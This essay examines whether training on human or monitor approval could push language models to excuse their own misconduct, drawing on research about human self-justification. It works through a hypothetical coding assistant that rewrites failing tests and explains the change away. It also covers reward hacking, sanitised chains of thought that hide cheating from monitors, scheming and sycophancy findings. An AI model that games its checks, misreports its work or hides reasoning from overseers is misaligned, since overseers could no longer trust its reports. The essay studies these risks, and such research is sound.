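# Training pressures that could lead AI systems to justify their own misconduct

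## Self-justification in people and the basic terms of AI training

Self-justification means giving reasons that make one's own conduct look acceptable when those reasons did not produce the conduct. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least the 1950s. Language models are programs that generate text and, increasingly, act on computers by writing commands. Self-justification now also matters to the people who build and oversee AI systems, because many language models write out reasons for what they do, and overseers read those reasons when deciding how much to trust the models.

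A bookkeeper at a small charity pays for a private dinner with the charity's card, which the rules forbid. When the treasurer asks about the receipt, she says the dinner was work because the guests talked about fundraising. A language model might make a similar excuse. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program without changing its tests, which are small programs that check whether the main one works. The assistant can't find the fault, so it rewrites the failing test to pass and explains that the old test was out of date and the user would have wanted it corrected. Either excuse might be partly true, but the bookkeeper used the card because she wanted a free dinner, and the assistant changed the test because that was the quickest way to get a pass.

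Many psychologists trace the bookkeeper's talent for excuses to her ancestors, whose survival depended on what the rest of their group thought of them. Those ancestors were under reputational pressure, which is selection or incentive that works through other people's judgment of one's conduct. A language model has no such ancestors, but its developers train it with reward, a number that often depends on how a human rater or another model evaluates its answer. Training raises this number by making the behaviour that earned it more likely. Whether such training recreates the human pressure depends partly on what that pressure is and whether the psychologists are right about it, which is less settled than readers of popular books on the subject might suppose.

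### Excuses, lies and self-deception

The bookkeeper's answer to the treasurer fits several quite different states of mind.

If she remembers that nobody mentioned fundraising, she is lying, because she asserts what she believes to be false so that the treasurer will believe it. Suppose instead that one guest did ask how the charity was doing. On her way to the treasurer's office, she searches her memory of the evening for anything that resembles work, finds that question and does not dwell on the three hours of gossip around it. This is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours, even though everything she recalls may be accurate. If she arrives convinced that she hosted a working dinner, she has also deceived herself, because she holds a flattering false belief about herself while having, or having avoided, the evidence against it.

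Or she may simply have misread the rules a month ago and thought such dinners were allowed. In that case her reason did lead to her conduct, and she made a mistake. All of these cases look the same to the treasurer.

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) separated accuracy goals (the wish to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is) from directional goals (the wish to reach a particular one). Kunda proposed that people with a directional goal search memory for beliefs and rules that could support the conclusion they want, and sometimes combine what they find into new beliefs that support it better. Someone who wants to expect academic success may recall more past successes than failures, then work out a theory of why a personality like theirs suits study. They do not notice that the search was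 selective, or that they might have argued the opposite with a different goal. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from earlier researchers.

In her account, people adopt the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often give up that conclusion when the opposing arguments are strong. So even private motivated reasoning involves something like an imagined audience, which is one reason the theories of self-justification are hard to distinguish.

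Kunda was also answering a serious objection from critics in the 1970s, who had pointed out that they could explain every experiment on motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. For example, a student with a good record who blames a bad mark on an unfair exam may be drawing the more plausible conclusion from what she already believes. Kunda responded by looking for the mechanism and showing how goals change which beliefs and strategies people use. The objection applies equally to the coding assistant. An explanation that favours the model may come from misreading the instruction, and one such explanation is not enough evidence to tell a misreading from motivated reasoning.

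The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes two paradoxes that arise if self-deception is modeled on lying to another person. In the static paradox, the bookkeeper must believe both that the dinner was private and that it was not, and nobody seems able to believe both in full awareness. In the dynamic paradox, being aware of the intention to deceive oneself ought to make the deception fail. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, used the static paradox to criticize the evolutionary theorists. He limited the term self-deception to acting in ways that keep one uninformed about unwanted facts, and called the selective handling of information "self-bias". By his definition, a bookkeeper who takes care never to open the card policy deceives herself, while one who reads it leniently is only biased. The looser definition above covers both cases and avoids the static paradox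 because it does not require anyone to hold two contradictory beliefs consciously at once.

### The reputational account

Most reputational accounts start from an argument by the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers. People can gain by deceiving others, but they suffer if they are caught. Listeners therefore benefit from spotting the signs of a lie: nervousness, visible self-control, and the mental strain of keeping both a true story and a false one in mind. A speaker who believes the false story has nothing to control and only one story to remember. Natural selection should therefore have favoured people who deceive themselves before they mislead others.

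He later extended the argument with the psychologist William von Hippel. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) lists two further advantages: self-deception removes the mental effort of lying, and it can soften the punishment if others discover the deception. The bookkeeper who sincerely thought it was a working dinner gets a warning, while a liar might lose her job. Von Hippel and Trivers added that people who think too well of themselves show more confidence than the facts warrant, and that confidence wins social benefits even without a particular lie. They answered the paradoxes by treating the deceiver and the deceived as different processes in one mind. A person can hold a true memory unconsciously and a false one consciously, or have conscious attitudes that differ from unconscious ones.

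Van Leeuwen argues in *Spandrels of Self-Deception* that self-deception is a by-product of the way human minds work and did not evolve for a purpose. A spandrel is the space left over beside an arch, and biologists use the word for traits that selection did not produce directly. He also objects to Trivers's definition, "active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind", because misrepresentation suggests simple error. If self-deception is a by-product, the analogy with AI training fails, because there was no evolutionary pressure toward self-deception for training to recreate. Self-deception might still appear in a model, but as a side effect of how the model processes information.

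The best-known image for the reputational account comes from the psychologist Robert Kurzban's book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, which compares the part of the mind that talks to other people with a government's press secretary. Kurzban treats the mind as a collection of modules, specialised processes that need not share information. The module that talks to other people works best if it holds a favourable picture of the person, even while other modules hold a more accurate one and use it for practical decisions. He points out, for instance, that people tend to avoid learning whether they have a serious and untreatable disease. Knowing would not help them medically, and if others found out, it might put off friends who would otherwise support them.

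The message has to be defensible as well as favourable. Kurzban gives the example of a tribe that admires lion tamers, where a false belief in one's own skill is useful only until someone opens the cage. We would therefore expect people to flatter themselves about matters that others cannot easily check and to be realistic about the rest. Much of this is reasoning from what would have been advantageous, illustrated with examples. It fits many observations but rules out few, though experimenters could test the prediction about checking.

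In *Why do humans reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) reach a similar conclusion, but they start from communication. Speakers can gain by misleading listeners, so listeners exercise what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They judge how far to trust the speaker and check whether the message coheres with what they already believe. A speaker who meets distrust can still persuade the listener by starting from premises the listener accepts and showing that the conclusion follows. In their view, reasoning evolved mainly to produce such arguments and to assess other people's.

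This would explain why people mostly look for evidence that supports their side, which helps in winning arguments, when finding the truth would require looking for evidence on both sides. Mercier and Sperber also cite evidence that reasoning about an intuitive conclusion tends to rationalise it instead of correcting it, and that reasoning steers people towards decisions that are easy to justify but not necessarily better. Their account does not require the bookkeeper to deceive herself, only to produce her arguments with a sceptical listener in mind, whether those arguments are good or bad, sincere or cynical.

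They distinguish inferences from arguments, a distinction that will matter for machines. An inference is a process that leads from some information to a conclusion. An argument is a representation that sets out premises and a conclusion. The causal steps of the process need not match the logical steps of the argument, and a person may have access only to the result of the process. When the bookkeeper lays out her reasons in order, she gives the treasurer an argument, but her thinking may not have followed that order.

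Philip Tetlock's experiments, as Kunda reviews them, mostly show that holding people accountable improves their thinking. People who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions when they judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. They were also less inclined to attribute a person's behaviour to character when that person had little choice. Tetlock and Kim asked people to describe test-takers based on their answers to a personality test. Accountable people wrote more complex descriptions, predicted further answers more accurately and were less overconfident. However, they also let irrelevant information water down their predictions more than others did.

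Two details limit what one can conclude from this. Tetlock found the benefit only when people learned of their accountability before they saw the information; telling them afterwards, just before they gave a judgement, changed nothing. The participants in these studies also had no reason to prefer one answer to another. The bookkeeper differs on both counts, because she has already had the dinner when the treasurer turns up and she strongly prefers one verdict. An audience alone evidently does not produce excuses, so the reputational account also requires that the person have something to defend.

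### Paying people to be convincing

Trivers's theory can be tested fairly directly by giving some people a reason to persuade others of their merits and seeing whether they privately come to think better of themselves. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, ran such an experiment with 288 participants, who first took an intelligence test. The experimenters told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two of a random group of four.

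What people say about themselves may differ from what they believe, so the experimenters gave participants a financial incentive to answer honestly. Each participant stated the probability of winning at which a lottery would be as attractive to them as receiving the same prize if they had finished in the top two. Under this procedure, which economists use widely, participants do best by stating the probability they actually believe, and inflating it lowers their average winnings.

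Those who expected to persuade gave themselves a 62.0% chance, against 57.8% in the control group. The difference of 4.2 percentage points was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049), and Schwardmann and van der Weele report that it was no longer significant without one member of the control group who had put the chance at 5%. They repeated the comparison with 400 new participants and found a larger and more clearly significant difference, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006). They also looked for other motives, such as wanting to feel less guilty about lying or to seem consistent in front of the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

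Next they tested whether private confidence persuades others. Before the meetings, each contestant saw a ball drawn from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls and five red for contestants in the top two, and five black and 15 red for everyone else. A black ball was therefore good news, but by chance some weak performers got black and some strong ones got red, which shifted their confidence for reasons unrelated to ability or charm. Each contestant then met an employer face to face and said one fixed sentence, filling in a percentage for their own chance of being in the top two. Employers earned more for accurate judgements. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points after controlling for the percentage the contestant stated, which suggests that employers were also responding to something besides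 the stated number.

One result went against the theory. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected confidence to matter more when employers had first followed a short tutorial on spotting lies, because the theory holds that self-deception is a defence against people who can spot them. In that version of the experiment, the estimated effect was negative, at −0.25, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The interval is too wide for this result to refute Trivers, but his argument depends on the step about detection, and the best experiment on the rest of the argument does not support that step.

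A second team, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), reports much the same pattern. Participants overestimated their performance more often when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way likely to bring good news, and the added confidence made them more persuasive. Von Hippel is a co-author, so this is not a test by sceptics. Because the search shows people avoiding evidence, it comes closer to self-deception than a high self-rating on a questionnaire would.

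Both experiments concern overconfidence about a test, and no participant broke a rule and had to explain it. The experiments give decent evidence that expecting an audience shifts people's private beliefs by a few points, but applying that finding to moral excuses requires a further assumption.

### Excuses that need no audience

The oldest rival to the reputational account is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. People feel discomfort when information conflicts with their beliefs or actions, and they want to relieve it. A smoker who knows that smoking kills can quit or find reasons to doubt the evidence, and finding reasons is easier. Progress Focused's *Motivated reasoning* (2017) says that dissonance can trigger motivated reasoning, which is Kunda's subject. On this view, the bookkeeper needs an excuse because she thinks of herself as honest and has just misused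 the charity's money, and she would need one even if no one else knew about the dinner.

In the classic experiment, published by Festinger and James Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on very dull tasks and were then paid either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Students paid one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did. The usual explanation is that twenty dollars is reason enough for a small lie but one dollar is not, so the students paid less changed their opinion of the tasks to match what they had said. Although both groups faced the same listener, the reputational account could still explain the difference, because someone who lies for a dollar looks worse than someone who lies for twenty and has more to gain by seeming sincere. Kunda complained that dissonance researchers had studied when dissonance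 arises much more than how people get rid of it.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks that the benefit of rationalising goes to the person who does it. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) notes that people act from habit, instinct and social norms as well as from reasoning. Habits, instincts and norms carry useful information, but not as beliefs that a person can think with. When someone acts from habit and then invents beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, the story is a false account of why they acted, but the beliefs in it may still be true. For example, a woman who has always avoided a certain street by habit might tell a friend that she finds it dangerous. She has made up this reason on the spot, but if the habit grew out of real trouble there, she now has a true belief to plan with. Cushman calls such a story a useful fiction.

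Cushman's critics mostly accept that rationalising evolved but dispute its function. Altay and Mercier (2020) argue that the data do not show people reasoning or deciding better because they rationalise. They think the data suggest that rationalising serves to manage reputation, and that it influences later behaviour because peers hold people to the reasons they have given. The bookkeeper who has told the treasurer that working dinners are fine, for example, will be expected to talk about work at the next one. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalising sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate, the reverse of the benefit Cushman proposes. Another commentary, *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), accepts that rationalising may make hidden intuitions accessible but calls it an over-reach to conclude that rationalising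 is mostly right on average. Cushman's idea best fits cases like the avoided street, where no one has done anything wrong. It fits the bookkeeper less well, because the excuse reflects no useful intuition about dinners.

### Does self-justification need a judge?

If the charity had no treasurer and nobody would ever look at the receipts, the simplest reputational account predicts that the bookkeeper would eat her dinner and think no more about it. Festinger would expect her to keep making excuses to herself for as long as she believed in the rule.

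An excuse made in private is only weak evidence against the reputational theory, because a tendency that evolved for audiences may operate without one, much as people crave sugar even when they have plenty of food. Mercier and Sperber also say that people reason proactively, expecting to have to defend their opinions later. It is more informative to change the audience and see whether the excuses change with it. If reputation drives self-justification, people should fit their excuses to whoever is judging and make fewer of them when the judge can check the facts. If conflict drives it, the audience should matter less than whether the person accepts the principle they broke. A bookkeeper who never thought the rule binding has nothing to reconcile, however many treasurers she faces. On Cushman's account, people should also make excuses for ordinary habits that break no rule, and make better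 choices afterward.

Psychologists cannot rerun human evolution without social judgment, but AI developers can run a similar experiment. They can train one copy of a model under a judge who reads its reasons and another under a score that ignores them, then compare what the two write. If only the first copy makes excuses, that would considerably strengthen the reputational account. If the second copy also makes excuses, after training that taught it a rule and then rewarded breaking it, conflict between conduct and principle may be enough to produce them. "Conflict" here means only that training has given the model two tendencies that favour incompatible behaviour. Festinger's discomfort is a feeling, but the comparison does not depend on a language model having feelings.

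### How developers train a model, and what they can read

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, using an enormous quantity of text, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. That text contains many examples of people excusing themselves, so a model can write a fluent excuse before anyone has rewarded it for anything. An excuse in a model's output is therefore not, by itself, evidence of pressure from training. The evidence has to come from a change in how often such excuses appear or what kind they are.

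After this first stage, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then uses these rewards to adjust the model, making whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward need not resemble pleasure, and the model need not know about it.

The reward can come from tests or from human judgment. A coding assistant might be scored by running tests, which pass or fail regardless of anyone's opinion. There is no test for a request such as "explain this contract to me", so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Asking people about every attempt would take too long, so developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which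 answers people will like. The reward model then supplies the scores. The assistant is therefore trained on a prediction of human approval, and where the prediction is wrong, it can learn to give answers that score well but that people would not like. Unlike reward from tests, reward from raters or a reward model fits the definition of reputational pressure fairly well, as long as it is based on the assistant's conduct or its account of that conduct.

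Reward hacking is earning reward by a route the designers did not intend. The assistant that rewrites the test has done it. Note that the tests involve no opinion and yet the assistant could cheat them, because the model had access to the thing that checked its work. (The lion tamer has no such access to the lion.)

Many current models write at length before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It can include plans, false starts and remarks about the task, and the user may see only the final answer. During training, a developer can score only the result or score the chain of thought as well.

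A monitor is a person or, more often, another model that reads a system's actions, outputs or chain of thought to find misconduct. If the assistant writes that it cannot find the fault and will change the test instead, the misconduct is easy to detect. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect what a system is doing from the evidence the system leaves. Controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to, for instance by leaving out a certain subject. High controllability is a concern for monitoring because a model that can edit its reasoning on request might also do so without being asked.

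A chain of thought is text that the model generates, and it may or may not record how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is how far a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. This parallels Mercier and Sperber's distinction between inference and argument, but researchers can intervene in a model's reasoning more directly than in a person's. They can add a hint to the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. A chain of thought can be unfaithful without being an excuse, as when a model gets a sum right by one method and describes another.

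Suppose the assistant that altered the test never mentions a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. It may talk about reading the files and tidying the code, and then edit the test. Researchers call a chain of thought obfuscated when it does not reveal misconduct that the model goes on to commit. This one is obfuscated by omission, or sanitised, because it leaves out the incriminating content and offers no excuse in its place. Alternatively, the chain of thought may mention the edit openly and argue that the instruction could not have been meant to cover an outdated test. This is self-justification, provided the argument did not bring about the edit. A monitor can see the edit in such a text, but the argument may persuade it that the edit was acceptable.

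The model's written reasons alone cannot show whether it believes the argument. Schwardmann and van der Weele faced the same difficulty with people, and solved it by asking them in private and paying them for accuracy. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to ask it about the test when the excuse brings no reward, perhaps by having it review the same edit presented as a stranger's work, and see whether it still calls the old test out of date.

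## The argument that reward from judges repeats the human pressure, 2017–2023

A language model in training can respond to the same task in different ways. Given the same broken program a thousand times, the coding assistant will mostly try to repair it, sometimes rewrite the failing test, and occasionally rewrite the test and explain why that was the right thing to do. Reward makes some of these behaviours more common and others rarer, much as natural selection does with traits in a population, although there is only one model and nothing reproduces.

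### How reward spreads a behaviour

Developers often train models with policy-gradient methods, which estimate how to adjust a model so that its average reward goes up. In the simplest version, the direction of the adjustment is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes, and J(θ) is the model's average reward. A trajectory, τ, is one complete attempt at a task, and R(τ) is its reward. At each step t, the model reads the text so far, sₜ, and adds the next piece, aₜ, chosen with probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The expression ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes that choice more likely, and E means an average over many attempts.

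The reward multiplies the whole sum, so every piece of text in the attempt gets the same push, including the reasoning, the command that rewrites the test, and the closing explanation. Developers usually subtract an average score from the reward first, so that below-average attempts get a push the other way. If a judge reads only the explanation and likes it, the reward also strengthens the private reasoning that came before it.

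This effect is limited because text that doesn't affect the reward appears in bad attempts as often as in good ones, so the pushes on it tend to cancel out over many attempts. A remark in the reasoning becomes reliably more common only if it is associated with higher reward, either because it leads to an action that gets more reward or because it persuades a judge who reads it.

It is easier to see where this leads if one treats whole behaviours as the unit. Let pᵢ be the share of attempts in which the model does i, and Rᵢ the average reward for doing it. A simplified round of training changes the share to

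pᵢ′ = pᵢ · exp(ηRᵢ) / Z

where η sets the size of the step and Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Biologists use nearly the same equation for competing variants in a population, with the number of offspring in place of exp(ηRᵢ).

In an invented example, a model has three behaviours. Honest repair earns an average reward of 0.3, because the faults are hard to find and many attempts fail. Openly rewriting the test earns 0.1, because the judge usually marks it down. Rewriting the test and giving a good excuse earns 0.8. The model initially does these in 60%, 39% and 1% of attempts, respectively, and η is 1.

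| Rounds of training | Honest repair | Open hack | Hack with a good excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 4 | 71% | 21% | 9% |
| 8 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 28% | 2% | 69% |

Honest repair gains at first because it outscores the open hack, which is common. A developer who checked after the fourth round would be pleased, since honest repair has increased and the open hack has nearly halved. But the excused hack outscores both, so honest repair loses ground once the excused hack is no longer rare. The excused hack overtakes honest repair just after the eighth round.

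Suppose the judge gets better at seeing through the excuse, so that the excused hack earns only 0.2. After ten rounds, honest work makes up 91% of attempts and the excused hack less than 1%. But if the judge improved less and the excused hack still earned 0.35, slightly more than honest work, it would overtake honest work after about 82 rounds and eventually dominate. Making the excuse rarer at the start has a limited effect. Starting from one attempt in 10,000, the excused hack still overtakes honest work after about 17 rounds. Only a starting share of exactly zero would keep it out permanently, because the update multiplies existing shares.

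These rounds do not correspond to steps in real training. Under the plain policy gradient, a rare behaviour gets few chances to earn reward, so it spreads more slowly at first than it does here. The simplified rule also treats the behaviours as separate, but a single network produces all of them, and changing one can change the others.

The equation does not inherently favour excuses. If a hack earned the most reward when the model kept quiet about it, silence would become more common. The equation also has no term for belief. Two models that write the same text earn the same reward whatever they believe, so a belief can become more common only if it changes the text or if the judge has evidence beyond the text.

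### When a verdict works like a reputation

Four conditions must hold for training to pressure a model into making excuses the way a group's opinion pressures a person, and a fifth must also hold for the model to deceive itself.

The argument applies only if the judge's verdict determines which behaviour persists. In RLHF it does, through the reward model, though the verdict need not be entirely human. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a process in which people label answers for helpfulness but a language model judges which are less harmful. A monitor's verdict need not affect the reward at all. If the monitor only alerts staff, the model's next attempt comes from the same parameters as before. But if the developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor flags something, the monitor's verdict shapes the model as directly as a rater's preference does. Merely discarding versions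 of the model that set off too many alarms is an intermediate case.

The judge also has to rely on the model's account. A rater who reads an explanation of a contract but has no time to read the contract itself is in the same position as the treasurer. A reward model that learned from such raters has the same weakness. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought depends on the model's account even more, since it has no other evidence. Developers can reduce that dependence by also showing the monitor the commands and the changed files.

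The argument requires that a good account of one's conduct be easier to produce than good conduct. A behaviour is easy for a model if it appears often enough in its attempts for reward to strengthen it. Honest work is as easy as anything else when the repair is simple, but when the assistant almost never manages the repair, three fluent sentences blaming an outdated test are much easier to produce than a working program, whether a rater or a monitor reads them. We should expect the pressure to grow as tasks get harder.

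An excuse increases reward only if detected cheating lowers it. If raters did not mind rewritten tests, rewriting them openly would earn as much as rewriting them with an excuse. In RLHF, the reward falls when raters recognise cheating and prefer another answer, and in monitor-based training the monitor's penalty lowers it. A harsher penalty for open cheating therefore makes a good excuse more valuable, unless the judge also gets better at telling excuses from honest work.

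So far nothing favours a model that believes its own excuse. Trivers's argument also requires a judge who can detect insincerity, which people reveal through voice and manner. A rater reading text may catch a contradiction but has few other cues, so RLHF mostly fails this condition. Monitors that read the chain of thought come closer to meeting it, because the model may write there that it intends to mislead. But the model can get past them by leaving that sentence out, without holding any false belief. A lie detector that reads the model's internal computations meets the condition more fully, provided that its readings feed into training.

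### Early warnings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour. In one task, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while a person watched on a screen from a single camera angle. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be gripping it. The team dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

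The hand could not make excuses, and we need not assume it had beliefs. But it learned to earn approval by appearing to have the skill that approval was meant to reward, without having it. The remedy gave the judge a better view but did not change how the hand learned, much like cutting the reward for the excused hack from 0.8 to 0.2.

Scott Emmons and colleagues later proved that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when people see only part of what a system does. In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (AXRP, 2024), he said deception had for a while been "a theoretical, a philosophical concern". He and his co-authors wanted to understand how it might arise in systems already in use.

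Much of the theoretical concern goes back to Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra considered a single powerful model that learns from human feedback to do many difficult tasks, such as writing software and forecasting. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith borrows her phrase "training game" for what a model does when it understands its training process and acts to score well. He also cites her for the claim that careless human feedback will reward AIs for seeming more safely motivated than they are. Cotra thought the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and the awareness of their situation to play the training game, so she expected little from near-term experiments.

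In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) introduced Trivers's work into the argument. He imagines developers who can reliably read an AI's beliefs and ensure that it asserts only what it believes. They could then uncover a dangerous plan by asking about it. Hendrycks thinks selection could defeat even this check, because an AI that sincerely believed its dangerous plan was safe would answer honestly and still mislead its overseers.

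Hendrycks mostly has in mind selection through competition among companies and governments, which copy the AI designs that do best. An honesty check would favour self-deceived AIs only if developers dropped or retrained the AIs that failed it, and if the false belief left an AI about as capable as before. Hendrycks does not work through either condition, and he calls his treatment high-level and simplified. He also cites a finding that 94% of academics place themselves in the top half of their field, which is good evidence of overconfidence but does not show that an audience caused it.

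Carlsmith argues that a politician who believes he is running to serve his country will convince voters more easily than one who knows he wants the status. AIs will probably face closer scrutiny for lies than people do, especially if researchers learn to detect lies from a model's internal workings. Training might then favour models that falsely believe they are aligned. He therefore advises developers to keep their lie detectors for testing and not to train on them.

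He thought something like this might well happen, but he gave it little space in his report, which is about scheming. He defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later, and his estimate of about 25% is for that outcome, not for self-deception. A model so self-deceived that it would never act on its hidden aim no longer counts as a schemer in his sense. If it would still act on that aim, he sees little difference between lying and self-deception, except that certain lie detectors might miss the self-deceived model.

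Both he and Hendrycks were writing about AIs with false beliefs about their own motives or plans. An assistant that knowingly breaks a rule and argues that the breach was acceptable is a different case. Hendrycks, in discussing Trivers, mentions rationalising only as something people do. Selection ought to produce this kind of assistant more easily than a self-deceived one, since doing so requires no judge who can detect insincerity.

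### Objections in principle

Some alignment researchers think arguments of this kind mistakenly assume that a model comes to want reward as a dog comes to want biscuits. A model's reward is a number used to change its parameters, and that number need never appear in anything the model reads. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right. It had learned a habit that coincided with reward during training, and a model trained on approval might likewise learn habits that earn approval without coming to want it.

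I think this is correct about reward, but selection does not depend on wanting.

In the invented example, the excused hack spreads whether or not the assistant cares what the judge thinks, or even knows that there is a judge. The objection matters more for what happens after training. An assistant with a habit of explaining away its shortcuts would do so for anyone, even for an automatic test that doesn't process explanations, while one that pursued approval would fit the excuse to the reader and drop it when nobody was reading. Training could produce either kind. Language models, unlike the agent in the video game, have processed a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen an aim that refers to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes seriously the risk from models that pursue reward, or a close substitute such as the return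 on a single action.

Unlike a person, a model carries no reputation from one attempt to the next. The bookkeeper's excuse protects her job and the treasurer's goodwill. The assistant starts each attempt with no memory of the last, and the rater does not know that it rewrote a test yesterday. Only the parameters persist. Each verdict changes them slightly, and later attempts come from the changed model. That is enough for selection, but it does not reproduce everything reputation does among people. Altay and Mercier suggest that peers hold people to the reasons they have given, but a judge who sees only one answer cannot do this. Training of this kind should therefore favour whatever excuse suits the current judge, even if it contradicts the previous one. Long tasks under a single judge would bring back some need for consistency.

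Training can also change a model's inner computation, whereas the bookkeeper's colleagues cannot rewire her brain, so developers might be able to remove dishonesty at its source. But in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that the reward in RLHF depends only on a model's visible behaviour. Training therefore strengthens whatever produced the approved behaviour, including any computation that produced a hack and concealed it. If developers scored the inner computation as well, they would have a judge that might detect insincerity, which is when Trivers's argument begins to apply.

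Byrnes thinks the human pressure acts on private thought more than RLHF does. In 2025 he proposed that people have an innate drive, Approval Reward, that makes it pleasant when friends and people they admire think well of them. In *Social drives 1* he adds that human brains, unlike most AI systems in the reinforcement-learning literature, can produce reward from a thought alone, so someone with no one around can get a little of it by imagining a friend's reaction. On this view, rewarding a robot for visibly following rules would teach it to want people to notice its obedience, but not to take pride in obeying. The brain circuit he proposes is still hypothetical. His account gives approval a central role in people, but he disagrees with Trivers about how self-deception arises, because he considers a specially evolved instinct for it neuroscientifically implausible.

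Models may make excuses simply because they imitate people, who also make them. Byrnes himself attributes the approval-seeking behaviour of language models largely to their imitation of humans. In the simplified update, imitation sets the starting shares and reward determines how they change, so both explanations can be true.

The same arithmetic suggests that the share of hacks with excuses can show whether the reward favours excuses themselves or only hacking. Suppose the reward comes from an automatic test that excused and unexcused hacks both pass, earning 0.8 each. Both kinds spread, and excused hacks rise from 1% of all attempts to nearly 2.5%. A researcher who counted only excuses would see them more than double, but the share of hacks with excuses would stay at one in 40 because the test does not reward the excuse itself. With the persuadable judge of the first example, excuses accompany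 about 97% of hacks after ten rounds.

Researchers should measure what share of the misconduct comes with an excuse, before and after training. Even if that share rises, something other than judges rewarding excuses could have caused it. Cheating and excuses often occur together in human writing, and the same network produces both, so reinforcing the cheating might also make the model more likely to excuse it. Comparing copies of a model trained with and without a judge who reads the excuses would isolate the judge's effect only if both copies cheated equally often.

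## What training on human approval did to models, 2023–2025

Researchers were testing whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead people well before anyone counted how often models make excuses for their misconduct. They mostly studied answers to questions, where a model can flatter or fool someone without having broken any rule. Their experiments are good evidence about what raters reward but much weaker evidence about self-justification, and other researchers dispute the best-known of them.

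### What raters preferred

The early work was on sycophancy, meaning seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right poet when asked. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

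In that last result, Claude 1.3 apologised for an error it had not made, which is the reverse of self-justification like the bookkeeper's defence of a dinner she should not have had. Still, both responses suit the listener. If training favours whatever pleases the current judge, a model will apologise to a judge who objects, and we should expect excuses only where the judge prefers an excuse to a confession.

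To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the answer they preferred. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised the odds that raters preferred an answer, with the other features held constant. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on new pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6%.

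The researchers also assembled 266 misconceptions, about half from existing collections and the rest generated by GPT-4, and wrote prompts in which a user stated each one. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 then scored corrections against sycophantic answers that agreed with the user. Each sycophantic answer was unusually polished because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

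Crowd workers without internet access made the same comparison between explained corrections and sycophantic answers. They too mostly chose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Since the workers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, those who chose the wrong answer were probably persuaded by it rather than flattered.

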